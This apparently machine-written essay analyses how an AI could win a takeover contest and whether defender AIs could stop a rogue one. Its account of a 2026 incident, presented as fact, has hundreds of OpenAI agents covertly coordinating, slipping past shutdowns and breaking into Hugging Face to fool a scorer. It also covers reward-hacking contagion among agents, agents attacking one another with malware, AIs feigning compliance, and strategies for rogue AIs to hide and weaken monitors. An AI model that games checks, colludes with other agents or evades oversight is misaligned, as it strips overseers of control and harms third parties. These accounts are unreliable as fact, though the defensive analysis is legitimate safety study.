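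An attack through computer networks requires the least equipment. Finding flaws that the rivals' AIs have overlooked might take months, but the attack could then spread within hours. The attacker must be able to find such flaws, but it doesn't have to be better than its rivals at everything. Such an attack rarely removes an opponent for good, because people can disconnect machines, restore backups and keep vital systems off the network. It is more useful for stealing computing time or spoiling a rival's research. Either could still settle the contest if the leader is growing so fast that a delay of a few weeks leaves the rival too far behind to catch up.

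Conquest by force takes much more. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al.) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first superintelligence to give its owner new weapons, swarms of drones and defences against nuclear missiles. Even a perfect design has to be tested and manufactured, so this route probably takes months or years and needs factories that other countries can see.

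Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to ending the contest. If an attacker can disable each of a rival's 1,000 warheads with 99 per cent reliability, about ten will survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of disabling them all, the attacker needs about 99.99 per cent reliability for each warhead. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that an early superintelligence could manage this, partly because countries can keep the systems that control their warheads off all outside networks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that Fearon also expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

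But retaliation deters only those who would lose something they value. Threats to its cities can deter a state. A single-goal AI would care only about its hardware and whatever else its goal requires, but opponents could still threaten those. Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could ruin electronics and power grids across a continent. An AI that runs on ordinary chips therefore has reason to avoid a nuclear war, unless it has protected enough of those chips.

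An AI's owner could win economically, without attacking rivals. If AI can do most kinds of work, then, as Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the amount of AI a country can run will matter to its economy roughly as much as labour does today. An owner with most of the chips could outproduce everyone else, but would need an enormous lead. Christiano estimated in 2014 that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget producing only a modest fraction of world output. With a 1,000-fold rise, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A company that spends 100 billion dollars a year would need only a hundredth of the productivity rise to reach the same output.

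Another participant objected that the team could steal wealth instead of creating it, and that controlling a small part of the world economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences. He saw one way the economic route could be sudden. If the world abruptly discovered that AI research was worth far more than anything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent.

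Taking over a government could need the fewest resources of any route, because it also brings control of the country's army, money and data centres. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to overthrow existing authority. An engineer who had secretly built in a way to command the system might be able to stage one. The final step could take days, though gaining enough access and trust might take years. The AI would need to be more trusted than its rivals, which is different from being more capable. Even then it would control only one country, and other countries with their own AIs would have a clear reason to unite against it.

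### Winning by numbers

All of these routes are easier for a superintelligence, but Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that an AI no cleverer than a person might be enough. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates, Karnofsky calculated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips, so their number might soon reach billions.

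Karnofsky accepted that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers, but thought a population of this size would find a way round that. Human allies could rent property and machines in their own names, or the AIs could appear to be working normally while using a company's servers for their own purposes. They would also have reason to behave well until they could win. He compared this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a real chance, and then rise together.

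Karnofsky asked whether AIs could defeat humanity, and he assumed that AIs around the world, including those people relied on for help, would join forces. He dismissed the idea of a balance of power among AIs because of that assumption. Without it, his calculation gives much less support to a single winner. A rival developer that trains a similar AI three months later also gets several hundred million copies. Only the leader has such a workforce for those three months, but after that the side with more chips has more copies. The argument does establish that a leader would not need superhuman intelligence if it could take or buy most of the world's computing power before its rivals caught up.

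### Striking before the lead is decisive

Rivals who expect to lose everything have reason to act while they still can. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that no superpower would let another turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Threatened states would sabotage the dangerous project, and the prospect of sabotage might deter everyone from starting one. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with secret interference in a model's training, continue with open cyberattacks and end with missile strikes on data centres or power plants.

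Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while this scheme would stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that it therefore depends on whether rivals can damage the project, not on whether the victim can identify the saboteur. They think such damage is currently easy to inflict. Leading projects need huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide underground, security at most companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

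Delaney breaks the prediction into three parts, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China expected this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that its sabotage would delay the American project by at least six months. If it did, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. By these estimates, the chance of all three is about 25 per cent.

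The main difficulty is knowing when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, which cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Research also takes place at many sites and may move faster than intelligence agencies can report on it. Spying is itself a danger, because the methods that reveal a rival's progress can also be used to steal its work. A country may lose everything if it misses a breakthrough, or start a needless war if it mistakes a national cloud-computing programme for a race to superintelligence. If each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, both have a reason to attack sooner.

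Rivals might have little time to act. In Bostrom's example, they have three months left if they wait for proof that an AI has reached the crossover, and they must rely on weaker evidence if they act earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, and that any race to superintelligence carries the same dangers, with or without their scheme. They also don't think deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how severe an attack would have to be to provoke that response.

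A country may also decide that it has nothing to lose by continuing. Researchers at RAND object that a country would be about as badly off giving up its AI programme as having it destroyed, so the threat may not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if such protection made projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that rivals could monitor the proposed limits or that sabotage would stop progress.

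*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why a race to superintelligence might be harder to restrain than a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize, V, exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can respond, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 10 and D is 100, V must exceed 120 when the strike has an even chance of success, and 1,000 when its chance is one in ten. The prospect of retaliation raises the price of attacking. In the AI race the model removes this restraint by assuming that the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot strike back. If Delaney and Fearon are right about nuclear weapons, that assumption is too strong, and the loser would keep a way to retaliate for some time.

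Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a different defence. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, so that it is harder to defeat, no matter who reaches advanced AI first. A rival would then need a larger lead to win. The strategy also relies less on detecting the critical moment, so countries would have less reason to attack on a false alarm.

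All these proposals are about states, and a rogue AI would have no territory to threaten and no government to negotiate with. Threats might not reach it in time, but people who know which buildings it runs in can cut the power or destroy the hardware, whether or not threats would deter it. The AI therefore has a strong reason to stay hidden and, if it expects to be discovered, to act before its advantage is complete.

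### Making victory last

To win permanently, an AI has to defeat its present rivals and prevent every later challenge. It would need to know who is building powerful AI and be able to stop them. Controlling chip production would give it much of this ability, because the factories are few and hard to hide. It would be less certain of controlling information. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that wider use of cryptography might make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control. He also required that no independent space colony be within reach, so the winner would have to decide who may leave the planet, or reach other places in space first.

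Challenges could also come from inside. A winner that runs as a million copies must keep them all working toward the same goal. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance each year that an error or a tampered update changes its goal, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one changes in any given year. The winner could regularly compare its copies and replace any that differ, though it would have to keep doing this indefinitely. A single altered copy would start with very few resources, and the problem is much easier than keeping human conspirators loyal.

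The winner can end the contest without destroying its rivals, because they are dangerous only if they can catch up. Suppose the defeated AIs together have half the winner's strength, and the winner stops their growth while doubling its own strength every year. After ten years, they have about one two-thousandth of its strength. Confirming that they had been completely destroyed would be harder, because a model's files fit on a few storage drives that somebody could hide. But a stored AI can do nothing without chips, so a winner that controls the chips has little to fear from it.

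Destroying a rival can also do the winner more harm than good. Delaney argues that even if the United States were certain to defeat China, a confrontation might divert resources from rapid growth at home, end profitable trade and leave some risk to American cities. He distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes success nearly certain, from an "overwhelming" one, which also lets the winner succeed with almost no losses.

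A single-goal AI with only a decisive advantage might therefore leave its rivals running under guard. As its advantage grew, removing them would become easier, while the chips and electricity they used would be just as useful to it as before.

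## Whether other AIs would stop a rogue one

Until a single-goal AI has a decisive lead, others can stop it, and many of them may be AIs too. People usually associate the claim that good AIs would stop bad ones with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Meta for years. An interviewer asked him about a hedge-fund bot that buys up food and then destroys the rest of the world's supply to raise the price. LeCun pointed to the "checks and balances built into society to prevent evil from having infinite power", in an answer that Gizmodo reprinted. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power in a few companies' closed AI systems a much bigger danger than everything else. On this view, spreading capable AI widely is a defence against a rogue one.

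The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. Its present weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak expects an unaligned superintelligence to be similarly limited if many others have superintelligence too. He uses computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it among attackers, defenders and everyone who is simply making money. He thinks the world can keep the peace about as well as it does now as long as the defenders' share is much larger than the attackers'.

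The outcome depends on how much computing power each side uses for attack or defence, and most computing power is used for neither. Suppose well-behaved AIs run on 99 per cent of the world's chips and a rogue AI on 1 per cent. If the well-behaved AIs spend only a hundredth of their computing power on defence, that is about as much computing power as the rogue AI has in total. Barak therefore wants developers always to reserve a fixed and sufficiently high share for safety. He doesn't claim that safety is guaranteed, and in the discussion of his essay he said that the rogue AI has to be as outmatched as North Korea is by the United States, not just as outmatched as Russia is.

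One of Barak's supporting points doesn't apply to a very capable single-goal AI. He observes that better judgement by the attackers would have prevented many large attacks, from Pearl Harbor to 11 September, because the attacks mostly failed to advance the attackers' own aims. Such an AI would be less likely to launch an attack that didn't serve its goal.

### What the defenders need

The defenders need more computing power than the rogue AI, but they also have to notice it, have permission to act against it, act before it is too strong to stop, and be free of whatever fault made it go wrong.

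Barak thinks detection matters more than prevention. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer from an AI needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to escape detection on every request. If each step of an attack has a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, an attack of 300 steps has about a 5 per cent chance of going unnoticed. An attacker that learns what raises the alarm and avoids it has a better chance.

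A defensive AI would have difficulty getting permission to stop a rogue one. The Existential Risks Observatory points out that its owner has to obey the law and would be liable for what it does. If the owner of a dangerous AI doesn't consent, perhaps only an official police AI could shut it down, and only once it had broken the law. An AI that gained power lawfully could not be shut down this way. However, a defensive AI might have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, which a rogue AI would have to steal or do without.

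The defenders may have more time if rogue AIs act too early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, another copy of the Observatory's analysis, gives reasons why a fairly weak AI might attack. Its developers may be about to delete or replace it, which would make even a small chance of success better than none, or it may overestimate its abilities. Failed attacks would warn people and give the defenders practice, but they would reveal little about an AI patient enough to wait.

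### Byrnes's reply

The best-known reply to the idea that other AIs would stop a rogue one is Steve Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). (AGIs are artificial general intelligences, roughly AIs that can do anything people can.) Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that powerful good AIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust even a good AI with drastic measures. Some dangers leave nothing to defend once they have begun, so someone has to prevent the bad AI from existing at all. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough.

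The defenders' limits put them at a further disadvantage, because an out-of-control AI can steal, lie and start wars without first getting different groups of people to agree, as Byrnes wrote in a passage that Max Ra quoted.

Byrnes sees only extreme remedies: forcibly preventing anyone from building rogue AIs, building a huge defence system after a catastrophe, or relying on friendly AIs that are not corrigible and so wouldn't wait for permission. Barak wants to avoid the last of these. He would have AIs follow detailed rules and let people decide when to break them, and he accepts that such an AI would never disobey a bad order for the sake of a higher principle. AIs of this kind are easier to trust, but Byrnes expects them to stand by while people argue.

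Whether other AIs would stop a rogue one depends largely on how drastic the necessary measures are. A company can authorise its monitoring system in advance to cut off any program that behaves suspiciously, so the system doesn't need anyone's consent before acting. But nobody is likely to give an AI advance permission to destroy data centres in another country. The earlier the defenders notice a rogue AI, the more they can do with the permissions people are willing to give.

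### Where attack is easier than defence

Whether the defenders' numbers help depends on the kind of attack. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Kind of attack | What helps the attacker | What helps the defenders | What greater numbers do for the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | One overlooked flaw can be enough | One repair can protect every copy of a program | Help to find flaws, but not to get owners to install repairs |
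| Disease | A pathogen spreads by itself | Clean air and protective equipment work against many pathogens | Speed up the design of vaccines more than their manufacture and delivery |
| Persuasion | Lies are cheap and easy to tailor | An honest source can build up a reputation | Help little if people distrust all AIs |
| Armed force | The attacker chooses the time and place | Governments already hold the armies and factories | Help a great deal if the defenders can combine in time |
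| Taking over chips | Stolen machines may be scattered across the world | Owners can inspect machines and switch them off | Help a great deal if owners cooperate |

In computer security, an attacker can find some flaws first even when the defenders greatly outnumber it. Suppose a widely used program has 200 undiscovered flaws, and the defenders search for them with 99 times the attacker's computing power. They should find any particular flaw first 99 per cent of the time, but the attacker should still be first to about two of the 200. The chance that it finds at least one first is about 87 per cent. If the defenders also catch nine out of ten intrusions before they do serious harm, the chance that at least one does such harm falls to about 18 per cent.

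Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, either. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. A faster AI would have shortened the research but done little about owners who didn't update their machines.

Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers, so that one catches what another misses. The Existential Risks Observatory warns that these layers are useless if the attacker can win outright in a single domain. That is true almost by definition, and the disagreement is about whether such a domain exists. An attack on computers alone would rarely be enough, since its victims can usually recover. A sufficiently deadly disease is a more plausible way to defeat people. It would not directly harm rival AIs, but they may still need people to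 run power stations and chip factories.

A commenter on Barak's essay argued that if superintelligent AIs squeeze a century of technological progress into five years, they may discover many lethal technologies, and defenders would have to cope with every one. If defenders have a 95 per cent chance of coping with each of ten such technologies, they have about a 60 per cent chance of coping with all ten. At 99 per cent each, the chance is about 90 per cent. Barak answered that this seemed to assume an infinite advantage for the attacker. The commenter replied that a finite advantage could be enough, since diverting an asteroid is possible in principle but nobody could have done it in 1825.

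Barak's best answer, given in the essay itself, is that aligned AIs should usually discover a dangerous technology first and have time to prepare if they have far more computing power. That helps against weapons that have a countermeasure. For weapons that have none, the defenders would have to use surveillance and force to stop anyone from building them, as Byrnes argues.

### The breach of Hugging Face

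In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers, and the defenders used AI to find out what the agents had done. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

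Many of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's technical report in August. Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave each other messages through a shared service. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

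OpenAI first thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but that they believed an automated scorer would check how they had done it. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents, which had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but the team on call advised that the test could continue. In early July OpenAI took the compromised service offline and tightened access to it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new way to exchange messages. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune he didn't know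 why leading AI companies weren't analysing their agents' logs, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models that sort the company's security alerts detected signs of an intrusion. Staff then tried to use AI agents built on leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

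In this case, the limits clearly hindered the defenders and not the attackers. But the obstacle was a crude filter, and the models behind it could have done the work. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted security teams, and any company could arrange such access before an attack. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on commercial models. It recommends keeping a capable open-weight model ready, but that depends on developers continuing to release models with enough hacking knowledge. Moonshot removed such material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which makes the model less useful to attackers and probably to defenders too.

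The breach is weaker evidence about whether defenders could stop a single-goal AI. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive or gain power, and they made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping them, but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack was already weakening. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including every central coordinator the investigators identified, and the attack had produced little that would help fool the scorer. An AI with an open-ended goal would not have stopped for either reason.

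The incident is also weak evidence that monitoring fails, because the most relevant monitoring was off. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks a later group of agents could hide inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to catch it, and recruit newer models as the company builds them. There is no agreed scale for measuring how close an incident is to a takeover, and these agents were far from controlling OpenAI. But the route she describes is a serious problem for the idea that good AIs will stop bad ones, because the rogue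 AIs would weaken or recruit the defenders before the defenders could stop them.

### Whether AIs would side with one another

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board once the attack was under way, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined partly because they thought the results would be widely useful and partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing so that the others would learn something.

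Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. He suggests this is partly because an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were a small minority, selected for bad behaviour. The figure of 90 per cent shows how readily such agents join one another, but it doesn't show what agents outside that minority would have done.

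The agents probably cooperated partly because of their training. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents and share what they find, and it believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. If so, developers can partly choose how readily their AIs cooperate with strangers, but this habit also makes AIs useful in teams.

AIs built on the same model don't always side with each other. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting instructions for the same code, such as translating it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some attacked the others with increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. At Hugging Face, the agents had different tasks but a common obstacle, so helping each other made sense. The two cases suggest that whether AIs cooperate depends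 more on their goals than on whether they are copies of one another. A defender with its own goal might therefore resist a rogue copy of itself, but it might also resist its owners.

AIs can also fail together without agreeing to, because they share a weakness. Suppose three monitoring AIs each miss 10 per cent of attacks. All three miss only one attack in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they are identical copies that make the same mistakes. If half of each monitor's mistakes come from a shared weakness, at least 5 per cent of attacks get through, however many monitors the defenders add. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different family of models than the agents they watch. That reduces the problem, but companies train on similar data with similar methods, and some train their models on a rival's answers, so models from different companies may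 still share weaknesses.

### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

The largest experimental test of whether AIs pick up bad behaviour from one another comes from Harvard Business School. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the plan for each experiment in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to give up and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

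Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, which was marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Team members also cheated without an example to follow, with 33 per cent doing so in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this to their being told, in one sentence of their instructions, that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

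In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34 per cent of these agents also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. The label therefore affects copying, probably because agents take acceptance as permission, but they can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat.

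The habit carried over to a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on this problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to that of the comparison group. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy seems to remove most of the effect.

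Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and nothing was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the first cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, though, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so cheating by one agent does not always spread to others.

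Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. In the networks, they held cheating to 12 per cent instead of 30. In smaller teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two, when the team's record did not mark the cheat as accepted. When it did, 82 per cent cheated even after a warning.

These results both support and weaken the case for AI defenders. The reviewer recognised nearly every cheat even though it was the same model that wrote them, so AIs can police their own copies when judging is their only task. The workers were less reliable because they had a problem to solve and the cheat offered a solution. A defensive AI that has to complete its own task while studying an attacker's methods might be tempted in the same way.

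The experiments don't show that AIs would join a rebellion, because cheating on a programming test is a small offence and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The models also behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. These differences support the advice to mix different models, but no company's models reliably resist copying cheats. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

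### AI defence programmes in 2026

After the summer's incidents, companies began to build AI defences on a larger scale. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced a free, open-source platform in September for monitoring AI agents and quarantining them if necessary. More than 100 other companies were involved. Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike had introduced AI models for cybersecurity, and Palo Alto Networks was selling a service that uses AI to find security flaws and recommend fixes. Companies had also proposed a shared system for reporting incidents and preserving records.

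Most of this was too new to have a record of success. The clearest practical achievement was still Hugging Face's response to the July attack. OpenAI has also used its own models to search its research systems for flaws, and plans to monitor its agents' reasoning much more closely. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said everyone needed to hope that controlling agents was an engineering problem, because otherwise it could not be solved. That hope is reasonable for agents that break rules to finish a task, but a single-goal AI would also study the monitoring platform, which is easy to do if the platform is open source.

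Some security teams are already struggling to choose among the new products, and running them takes computing power that could otherwise do paid work. Barak thinks safety may eventually require more computation for monitoring AIs than for the work they do. If the two were equal, a company would get half as much work from its chips. Defenders who start with many times a rogue AI's computing power could keep this up for a long time, but if the two sides had nearly equal computing power, it would be a far greater handicap than any safeguard developers have measured so far.

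## What competition selects for among many AIs and their makers

AIs with fewer limits could take over gradually, without any of them planning it, winning a war or gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If they earn more money, win more customers or copy themselves faster than limited systems, they will make up a growing share of all AIs.

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass their differences on, and that some differences lead to more successors. Genes are only one way to meet these conditions. Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI increasingly meets them. Models vary because developers train them differently, deployment and distillation spread their traits, and models compete for computing power, money and attention.

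Lo and Zhao cite Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition among developers can favour AIs that preserve themselves and acquire resources. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI never to get caught breaking it. The second AI can commit any profitable crime that nobody would notice. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. They will also drop human checks that slow their AIs down, which leaves people less able to correct the next generation. An AI that spreads at others' expense is selfish in this sense, even if it doesn't intend anything.

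The argument that a single-goal AI would win relies on a weak assumption, that extra options make an AI spread faster. For now, people decide which AIs to copy, and they often prefer obedient ones. Dogs far outnumber wolves for much the same reason. The measured disadvantages of limits are also small so far.

A small advantage can still compound, as it does when resources are reinvested. If an unlimited type makes up 1 per cent of all AIs and multiplies 5 per cent faster than the rest in each generation, it reaches half the population after about 94 generations and 99 per cent after another 94. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and put its length at three months to a year, so reaching half would take between 24 and 94 years. If AIs redesigned their successors every week, it would take less than two years.

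### When success limits itself

An advantage may not stay constant for 94 generations. If it equals 5 per cent minus a quarter of the type's share of the population, it is 4.75 per cent at a share of 1 per cent, 2.5 per cent at a share of 10 per cent, and zero at a share of 20 per cent. Above that, the type multiplies more slowly than the rest, so its share settles at 20 per cent.

Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, because a type's success depends on how common it is. AIs that cheat might follow this pattern. While they are rare, few customers check for cheating. As they become common, customers demand inspections, security companies study their methods, and other AIs stop trusting them. The stronger this reaction is, the smaller the share at which the type stops spreading. If the advantage fell by only an eighth of the type's share, the type would reach 40 per cent, and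 if it fell by a twentieth of that share or less, the type would take over.

Millidge uses frequency-dependent selection to argue that competition among many AIs would usually produce diversity. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. He argues that improving one ability brings diminishing returns, and that energy spent on one ability is not available for another, which favours specialists. He adds that each new species creates opportunities for others, and the more common it becomes, the more they gain by countering it.

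Millidge also expects competition to produce cooperation. A group whose members work together can beat individuals who fight one another, but only if it can deal with members who cheat. He thinks affection, anger at cheats and ideas such as justice developed because they help groups cooperate and deal with cheats, and that a society of AIs might develop something similar.

This happens only under certain conditions. The most important is that the agents have roughly equal power, because an agent stronger than all the others together can ignore their rules. Agents also need something to gain from working together, ways to prevent cheating and deception, memories of how others behaved, and good communication. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them. Millidge sees a rule such as "do not steal" as a shortcut for agents that can't work out every case. An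 AI that could work out every case might cooperate until the best moment to stop, though he allows that this moment might never come.

Cheating gains an AI less when its partners remember it. Suppose two AIs each gain 3 from an honest deal. An AI that cheats gains 5 once, then only 1 from each later deal because its partner no longer cooperates. Honesty gains at least as much on average if, after every deal, there is at least an even chance of another. An AI that can drop its identity and return as an unknown copy avoids the later losses, so it has less reason to be honest.

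The main objection to Millidge's view also rests on copying. In the comments on his talk, one reader argued that people's habits of cooperation make them easy to exploit and would collapse once flexible, selfish, fast-copying AIs appeared. Another compared an AI that copies itself onto every new chip to a horde of zombies.

I think the speed of copying is the strongest part of this objection. Frequency-dependent selection protects a population only if its other members can respond in time. If the ratio of selfish AIs to other AIs doubled every day, selfish AIs would go from 1 per cent of the population to half in less than a week. Defenders who needed a month to adapt would be too late. But copies need chips, and new chips arrive too slowly to support that growth, so a selfish AI would have to take over existing machines. Whether it could do that quickly depends more on computer security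 than on evolution.

Even if diversity survives, people may not benefit from it. The ocean has kept many kinds of plankton while countless species have died out. Another commenter pointed out that people have cooperated mainly with others of similar power, and their treatment of other species is not encouraging.

### Selection by people

People could make helpfulness an advantage by rewarding the AIs that help them. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI either spends all its resources on growth or uses some of them to provide a service to people. In each generation, a failure, such as a flaw in shared software, may hit every AI of the same family at once. People then restore AIs, favoring those that helped them.

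Helping people therefore works as insurance. If people always recognise helpful AIs, and AIs cannot restore themselves, a wholly selfish family dies out at the first failure. The family that grows fastest in the long run helps people in a share of its actions equal to the chance of a failure divided by the cost of helping, to a maximum of 100 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of failure per generation and a 10 per cent cost, it helps people in half of its actions.

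The insurance loses its value if AIs can recover without people or if people reward the wrong ones. With the same figures, selection favours no helpfulness at all once AIs can restore themselves about 53 per cent as well as people can, or if people misjudge more than about a quarter of AIs. People may also neglect the checking, since it takes effort and even those who do none of it share the benefits.

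Even if AIs are somewhat helpful, they may not help enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model 1,000 times, changing only the timing of the failures. In 52 per cent of the runs, AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing.

People can also punish selfish AIs by restricting their copying, but harsher penalties are not always better. In another version of the model, inspectors misjudge 10 per cent of AIs, in both directions. Complying with human wishes reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to comply reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. An AI that the inspectors judge selfish loses a further part of its growth as a penalty. The table compares each type's growth with that of an AI with none of these reductions.

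| Penalty | Openly selfish | Really complies | Pretends to comply | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30 per cent | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90 per cent | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

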